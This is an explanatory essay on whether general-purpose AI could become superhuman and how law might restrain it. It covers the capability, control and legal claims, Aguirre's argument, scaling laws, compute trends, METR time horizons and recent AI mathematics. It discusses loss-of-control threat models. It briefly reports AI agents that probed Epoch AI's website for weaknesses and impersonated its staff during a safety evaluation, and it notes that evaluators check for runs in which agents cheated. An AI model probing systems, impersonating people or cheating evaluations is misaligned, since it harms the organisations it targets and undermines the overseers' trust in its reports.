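# Whether general-purpose AI could become superhuman, and how far law could restrain it

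## The three claims and the terms they use

General-purpose AI is software that can do many different intellectual tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing a computer program, translating a letter or working through a chemistry problem. ChatGPT is the best-known example. For most of the field's history, AI systems did one job each, such as playing chess or recognising faces. General-purpose systems became good enough for wide use only in the early 2020s. Their rapid improvement since then has led many researchers to argue that they will overtake human experts, that people will struggle to govern them when they do, and that governments should pass laws to hold them back.

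That argument contains three claims. The capability claim is that AI systems will come to outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. The control claim is that such systems will be hard to govern, either because they pursue goals their makers did not intend or because companies, courts and governments cannot keep up with them. The legal claim is that the law must therefore limit who may build such systems or how they may build them, or ban building them altogether.

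The three claims are separable, though people often accept or reject them together. Someone can expect superhuman AI and think it will be manageable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, records that some researchers expect monitoring to catch and stop dangerous behaviour before it gets out of hand. Someone else can expect serious trouble with control and still oppose legal restraint, perhaps because she thinks a country that holds back will lose the lead to one that doesn't, or that legislators will aim at the wrong target. A third person can think superhuman AI is a fantasy and still want strict laws, because criminals already use present systems to attack computers. But a law against that kind of misuse would look different from a law to stop companies building a superhuman system, so it matters which claim a given law rests on.

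### How developers make and run a model

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as some text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It contains layers of simple computing units, and each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which nobody writes by hand.

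Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. The developer feeds in a stretch of text, and the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words and is scored on how much probability it gave the right one. An algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the score, and adjusts it accordingly. Repeating this over an enormous body of text takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers call this stage pre-training. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers. They then have it attempt tasks and adjust the weights to favour attempts that human raters prefer or that a checker can confirm, such as a correct sum or a program that runs correctly.

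When a person then asks the model a question, the chips run the input through the network without changing the weights, a process called inference. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so more computation during inference can also improve results.

Developers choose the data and the scoring, and training produces the behaviour. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) contrasts this with conventional software, such as a top chess program, which may make a move that no human could have foreseen but will only play chess. A general-purpose model may also surprise the people who trained it with the kinds of things it can do.

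Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than the total. Aguirre estimates that training models such as GPT-4 and its rivals took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He calculates that if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, matching that total would take around a billion years. Regulators like the measure because they can count compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

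All that calculation produces a file of weights. Whoever holds the file can copy, run and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. A developer builds one by adding software that gives a model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, and runs it in a loop of planning, acting and checking the result. A chatbot and an agent can use the same weights, so a company can sometimes turn one into the other without training a new model.

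Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The definition does not specify whose intentions count. A system that obeys its user perfectly will help that user commit fraud if asked, while one that puts the public good first will sometimes refuse its owner's requests. Alignment also does not settle the control claim by itself, because obedient systems controlled by a few people could still be very hard for everyone else to govern.

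Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct important AI systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared a number of official definitions and found no common one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a much higher bar, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that kept running for an afternoon after its operators tried to stop it would plausibly meet the European definition but fall well short of the report's. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the higher bar because emergency planners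 need to tell catastrophes from lesser failures. Loss of control can also be passive. In passive loss of control, no system resists anybody, but people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer really in charge.

### Breadth and level of ability

How many tasks a system can do is a separate question from how well it does them. In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the match as an early example of superhuman performance on a single task. An early chatbot could attempt many more tasks, such as writing a poem or answering a tax question, but might do them all worse than a competent professional.

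In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put performance and generality on separate axes. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them as describing performance as the "depth" of a system's capabilities and generality as their "breadth". They graded performance against skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the resulting grid. It classes the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. It classes ChatGPT as general but gives it the lowest grade, "emerging", which means about level with an unskilled person or somewhat better. Those ratings are three years old and general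 systems have improved a great deal since, but the grid still helps explain the capability claim, which is that one system will be both broad and better than the experts.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the grid has only two columns. They proposed five levels of generality instead, the top one being a system that can do every human cognitive task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, sets the two schemes side by side. The objection is a good one, because real systems can do very well on hard examinations and then fail at something basic. Suppose a system beats the experts in nine fields out of ten and is mediocre in the tenth. Whether it outperforms them at "nearly all" tasks depends partly on how tasks are counted, and people will count them differently. In *Measuring Progress Toward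 AGI* (2026), Google researchers try to make the counting less arbitrary by listing the aspects of human cognition that a general system should match.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. It is the most common term in this debate and probably the least helpful, because people who agree about everything a system can do could still disagree about whether it is AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Aguirre sets it at top expert level across essentially all cognitive tasks, which no human has ever reached. He also mentions a leaked contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

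Two narrower terms avoid most of the confusion. Superhuman general-purpose AI outperforms human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds, or whole human institutions, in nearly every field. Politicians and campaigners often say "superintelligence" when they mean something closer to superhuman general-purpose AI.

### Where the idea came from

The worry is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The comparison is slightly inaccurate because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out, the machines in Butler's book never take control. The inhabitants, fearing what machines might become, have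 destroyed them and banned new ones, which makes the novel a precursor of the legal claim.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machine intelligence could keep increasing. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

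Good therefore accepted the capability claim and saw the control problem clearly, but he favored speed over restraint. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts, but the error doesn't undermine his reasoning about machines that design machines. He was more accurate about the method, guessing that the first such machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry.

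The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name and form in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a superintelligence as any mind that thinks far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition does not mention motives, and Bostrom argued that almost any goal could be combined with almost any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent.

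### Aguirre's argument, step by step

An essay by Aguirre gives the fullest single statement of the whole argument, from capability to law. Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He published the essay in 2023 as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, revised it in 2024 and expanded it in 2025 into *Keep the Future Human*. The gates in the original title separate AI that people can still compete with from AI that they cannot. The argument has seven steps, which differ in kind.

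1. Training produces systems whose behaviour developers cannot reliably predict and whose inner workings they cannot read. This is an empirical claim.
2. More compute and known techniques will produce superhuman general-purpose AI within years. This is a prediction from measured trends.
3. Companies and countries are racing towards it and will not stop unless someone makes them. The race is an observable fact, and the rest is a prediction.
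4. Such systems would concentrate power, displace workers, spread the means of mass destruction, raise the risk of war and slip out of human control, and many of these dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. This is a prediction, and the least testable of the set.
5. People can get most of what they want from AI by building capable but controllable tools instead. This is partly a prediction about tools and partly a judgement about which benefits matter.
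6. Governments can prevent superhuman AI, chiefly by capping compute, because a handful of companies make the necessary chips. The bottleneck is a fact about the supply chain, and the willingness of governments to use it is a prediction.
7. Humanity should therefore choose not to build superhuman AI, at least until it can do so safely and has decided to as a whole. This is a value judgement.

The evidence is firmest for the argument's claims about the present, namely how training works, who is racing and who makes the chips. The timing relies on the guesses of one informed person, Aguirre. He listed the human abilities that the general systems of mid-2024 lacked and estimated how each would reach human level. He gave planning an 85% chance of getting there through some combination of known techniques and a 5% chance through a new idea. For an internal model of how the world works, he put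 the chance of a new idea at 30%. He concedes that one of the core abilities might need something new.

He is less careful in describing what people think about the risk. He writes that there "isn't even controversy" about it among the people building these systems, based on a statement signed by the heads of the leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that views on loss of control vary greatly among experts in general, from those who think human extinction is plausible to those who think the whole scenario is implausible.

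Aguirre's argument depends on the step about tools more than its place in the list suggests. If only superhuman systems could cure certain diseases, restraint would lead to deaths, and a reader could accept every danger he names and still reject his conclusion. Aguirre answers that people can always build such a system later but probably cannot undo it once they have. That is a strong reply, but waiting would still harm people who are ill now, and it remains an option only as long as every capable country and company also waits.

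### The main camps

Aguirre and others want governments to ban superhuman general-purpose AI until there is good evidence that people can control it and broad agreement that they want it.

Supporters of regulated development would let companies keep building AI under legal duties, such as testing models before release, admitting outside inspectors and paying for the harm they cause.

A third camp thinks existing law and ordinary adaptation will be enough. It expects AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, giving courts, regulators and employers time to adjust.

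The last camp doubts that superhuman AI is near. The researchers Gary Marcus and François Chollet have argued that scaling up existing methods would not be enough, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gave an estimate that few forecasters would defend today.

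## How more computation and training make AI systems more capable

Aguirre and the researchers who doubt that superhuman AI is near disagree mainly about whether more computation, combined with existing techniques, will produce it. Aguirre expects that it will, while the doubters think present systems lack something that computation can't supply. Knowing where a model's abilities come from helps in judging between these views. Training on text is the oldest source, and since 2024 developers have relied more and more on practice, longer reasoning and outside tools.

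### Learning from text

Pre-training rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the next word, but some next words are hard to predict without physics. Suppose a passage reads "the stone took two seconds to reach the water, so the bridge is about". A model whose weights encode something like the law of falling bodies will put more probability on "twenty metres" than a model that has only learned which words tend to follow "about".

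Developers measure a model's prediction error with a number called the loss. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and average the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0, while a loss of 3 means the correct token typically got a probability of about 5%.

### The 2022 scaling law

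By 2020 researchers had found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. They recommended putting most new compute into size: with ten times the budget, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Their formula for the loss, L, is:

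L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from using a finite model, and the third is the added loss from using finite text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, since each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

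With a fixed compute budget C, a larger model (N) must be trained on less text (D). Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss and setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when αA/N<sup>α</sup> equals βB/D<sup>β</sup>. There, a 1% increase in model size would reduce the loss by the same amount as a 1% increase in text. The exponents α and β are fairly close, so the best N and D both grow roughly in proportion to the square root of compute.

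Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the text, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. The formula gives these figures for Chinchilla and for an imaginary model with ten times as much of both:

| | Chinchilla | Ten times both |
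|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for finite text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A hundredfold rise in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 0.12. The typical probability of the correct token rises only from 14% to 16%, but the part of the loss above E, which is the only part any model can reduce, halves. The advantage also multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the larger model would give the correct text about 10<sup>53</sup> times as much probability as the smaller one.

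The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their constants too coarsely. With the new constants, the two losses are 1.97 and 1.89, so the hundredfold increase reduces the loss even less. The new fit also agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied that a developer should use about 70.

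The best model size also depends on the type of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web pages and got a best size of 70 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, compared with 40 billion using the original constants. The rule of equal growth has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the rule holds despite doubts about the model sizes Hoffmann and colleagues reported. However, many developers now break it on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

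Extrapolation is a bigger problem for forecasting AI. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models widened. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. The alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute a larger model would need to reach the same loss. So although the formula is good evidence that more compute will lower the loss, it doesn't reliably show how much compute a particular loss will take.

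### From lower loss to new abilities

A developer who could forecast the loss perfectly still would not know what the model could do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with chemistry or contract law, so a model could get much better at chemistry while its loss barely changed.

Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 11% of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 95%, it will finish about 60% of the time. Someone who scores only finished tasks will see a sudden new ability, even if accuracy on each step has improved steadily. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues cite research of this kind to argue that "emergent" abilities are often just a product of the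 chosen measure. That is probably true of many reported jumps, but a jump can still be real for users, because a program that nearly works is of little use to them. Aguirre thinks larger models will almost certainly have new abilities, but that it is hard to predict which ones.

### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text as people would, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, perhaps sixteen, with some randomness so that they differ. The program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. It then moves on to new problems.

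This kind of training doesn't require a human-written solution for the model to copy, so it can reinforce methods that no human text contains. But some attempts must succeed. If all sixteen fail, the algorithm gets no useful signal from the problem, so a model needs considerable ability from pre-training before practice helps. The training also needs a reliable way to check answers. Developers started with mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, while a legal strategy is much harder to assess.

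This training has had a large effect. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the field, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first models with this training in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without it (*Trends in AI*, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), also attributes the major recent gains to more reinforcement learning. The 2022 law does not cover these gains because it predicts only the loss from pre-training.

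### Longer reasoning and outside tools

A network does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, and a hard problem may need more than that. If the model writes out intermediate steps, it can use the result of one step in the next and correct earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes the extra writing worthwhile by favouring long chains of reasoning that end in correct answers.

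The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that further gains will become expensive. In charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the model's score on a school mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the score rose about half as fast with reinforcement learning, Ord calculates that a developer needs 10,000 times more of it to match the gain from 100 times more compute for answering. He concludes that most further gains will come from using more compute per answer, which someone has to pay for at every use.

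Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer answers useful, but doubts the figure of 10,000 because the charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because better training algorithms can make the slope steeper. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by December a newer one needed about 5 million. New abilities may therefore be too expensive for most people at first and cheap two years later.

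Tools make a model more capable without changing its weights. A model that is unreliable at long multiplication can use a calculator, and one that writes software can run it, read the error message and try again. Aguirre uses the word "scaffold" for a program that calls a model repeatedly and feeds the output of one call into the next. For example, one model might write a plan and a second might look for flaws in it. Some laws rely on the amount of compute used in training, which can understate what a system with tools and scaffolds can do.

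### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. This is roughly the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs multiplied by the annual improvement in chip performance per dollar, which is about 1.5-fold. In February 2025 Grok-3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first model in Epoch AI's records to be trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

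Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, but nobody knows how fast this algorithmic efficiency is improving. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of around three- to fourfold. Hans Gundlach estimates only 1.6-fold in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16- to 60-fold.

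The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach holds the data and the model size fixed, so his estimate excludes the benefits of better training text. The MIRI estimate is based on the model that reaches a given level with the least training computation. Other models may have reached that level already, and the new model can learn from a stronger model's answers. Ho thinks better data explains much of the progress that people credit to better algorithms.

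Growth in compute and gains in efficiency may not be independent, so it may be misleading to multiply them, which at Ho's best guess would make each year's progress equivalent to a fiftyfold increase in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. With small models they could explain less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from improvements that help large models more than small ones, above all the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that in the team's experiments the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that pattern holds, slower growth in compute would also slow the gains in efficiency. Ho warns that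 the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and that the team extrapolated from there to 10<sup>23</sup>.

### What could slow the growth

Money is probably the tightest limit on the growth of compute. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You puts world spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year, while the world's total has been tripling. OpenAI could outpace the total because the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of it at the end of 2025. He calculates that once they have taken most of the rest, quadrupling every year would require world spending to more than double every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. He thinks this is possible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Otherwise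 he expects compute to keep growing, but more slowly.

Adding compute also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can buy chips within about six months, but that a very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. The largest data centres already need about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

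In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* weighed these limits and judged that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Under the 2022 recipe of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times as many as Chinchilla used. There may not be that much good human writing. But developers can repeat text, add images and video, or have models generate new material, and practice on checkable tasks needs much less writing. A shortage of text is therefore a bigger threat to the 2022 recipe than to progress in general.

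### Whether something is missing

Some critics think this growth will not be enough. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, stored knowledge and internal models of the world, because he thought networks trained on data alone would remain unreliable. Aguirre replies that this is an argument against scaling alone, not against combining techniques. An agent that calls a calculator or a proof checker is already a kind of hybrid. Marcus can fairly say that developers have moved in his direction, but the more easily they can add what was missing, the weaker his grounds for expecting a long delay.

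In the *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet objects that deep-learning models are large curves fitted to data and struggle to adapt to situations unlike those they trained on. This is a fairly good description of a model that answers in a single attempt. But a model that tries another approach when its first one fails is doing something that resembles adaptation, even though its weights stay the same. Experiments are needed to show how well this works on truly unfamiliar problems.

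Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that errors must accumulate in any system that writes one token at a time. If one token in 1,000 contains a fatal mistake, a 1,000-token answer will be right only 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the model can never recover from a mistake. Ord's charts, however, show scores rising as models reason for longer. LeCun's other argument is harder to answer. He holds that text contains too little about the physical world, and that machines will need to learn how it behaves from video and from acting in it.

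Aguirre's list of missing abilities makes such objections easier to check. It has 15 entries, and these are six of them, with the odds he gave in 2024 that each would come from more scale alone, from known methods, or only from new ones:

| Ability | More scale | Known methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Agency | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 75% | 20% |
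| Originality | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| World model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Sentience | 5% | 10% | 85% |

Aguirre considered known methods the most likely route for 11 of the 15, so his forecast did not rely on size alone. Each row adds up to 100%, so there is no separate category for an ability that machines never match.

AI reasoning has developed as he expected. An earlier draft of the essay said that no system could reason carefully through many steps, but he removed that sentence when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which used reinforcement learning, a decades-old method. AI systems can now act as agents too, sometimes with unwelcome results. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a report on AI agents that probed Epoch's own website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff in October 2026, during another organisation's safety evaluation.

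Learning and memory are only partly solved. An agent can keep notes and reread them, and some models now handle very long inputs efficiently. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the delay before an answer grows almost in proportion to the length of the input for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, but with the square of the length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Rereading notes is still a poor substitute for what a person learns over a year in a job, and Aguirre's 20% for new methods still looks reasonable.

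Originality is harder to judge. Aguirre estimated an even chance that scale alone would produce it. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had given six recent models tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. But a model can fall short of that standard for many reasons besides a lack of original ideas. There may never be an agreed test for sentience, the capacity for experience, but Aguirre points out that a system could probably be extremely capable without it.

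### Claims of mathematical impossibility

van Rooij and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. A problem is intractable, roughly, if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer could cope. They imagine an engineer with perfect data on what people do in different situations and any learning method she likes. She has to find a program, below some maximum length, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. She doesn't even have to succeed every time.

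The proof by van Rooij and colleagues works by reduction from a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver gets example questions with yes-or-no answers, along with a promise that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. An engineer with a fast learning method could solve the puzzle by running the method on the examples and checking whether the result beat a coin toss. Since no fast method solves the puzzle, she can't have such a learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's systems are "decoys" that will always go wrong in a vast number of situations.

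Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in the proof that machine learning can't feasibly produce human-level AI. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data, including data built to be unlearnable, but engineers only need one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that computers can't learn to recognise objects in photographs, which they have done well since 2012. He concludes that nobody has proved human-level AI unachievable, but doesn't claim that it is achievable.

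Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to systems that copy people. A superhuman system has to get better results than people do, and a model that practises by having software check its mathematical proofs isn't learning from a record of human behaviour.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a narrower result, that no system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at once. It defines an accurate system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be accurate, and a human-level reasoner as one that can always match what humans can do. But human experts make false claims too, so a machine could outperform them without being perfectly accurate.

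## How present systems compare with people

As of December 2026, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, yet leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Both facts matter to the capability claim, which requires one system to outperform experts at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### What would count as evidence

In a fair comparison, people with suitable skills attempt the same task as the system under the same conditions. A system that beats the median volunteer may still be far behind a good specialist, so only a comparison with specialists can show that it is superhuman.

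The tasks should also be new to the system. A model trained on a question and its answer may just repeat that answer, so the makers of many tests keep most of their questions secret. Unsolved problems are better still, because their answers cannot have been in the training data.

An average score can hide how reliable a system is. A model that scores 95% may fail the same 5% of questions every time, or its errors may fall on different questions each time. An employer who knew which questions the model always failed could avoid giving it those, but if the errors were unpredictable, she would have to check every answer.

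Length matters too. Exam questions take minutes, while a project at work may take weeks, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it, which is usually several times shorter.

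METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. It then runs an agent six times on each task, has reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t:

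P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of 24 minutes or less. An agent with a long horizon can therefore be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with growth from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months. METR's first estimate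 of the doubling time, which covered 2019 to early 2025, was seven months.

"One week" is a rough figure. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but human times for very long tasks are often educated guesses.

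ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the new tasks, a measured horizon of 40 hours could correspond to a true horizon of 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how capable it is.

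Doublings also differ in difficulty. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was probably less impressive than it looked, but all the growth since March 2025 has been at time horizons above 30 minutes.

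### Problems that people had not solved

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős thought that, however someone arranged points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

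On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly. One such problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known fast method guarantees about 88% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast method can do it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. Her assessment is evidence that models can do more than recombine familiar arguments.

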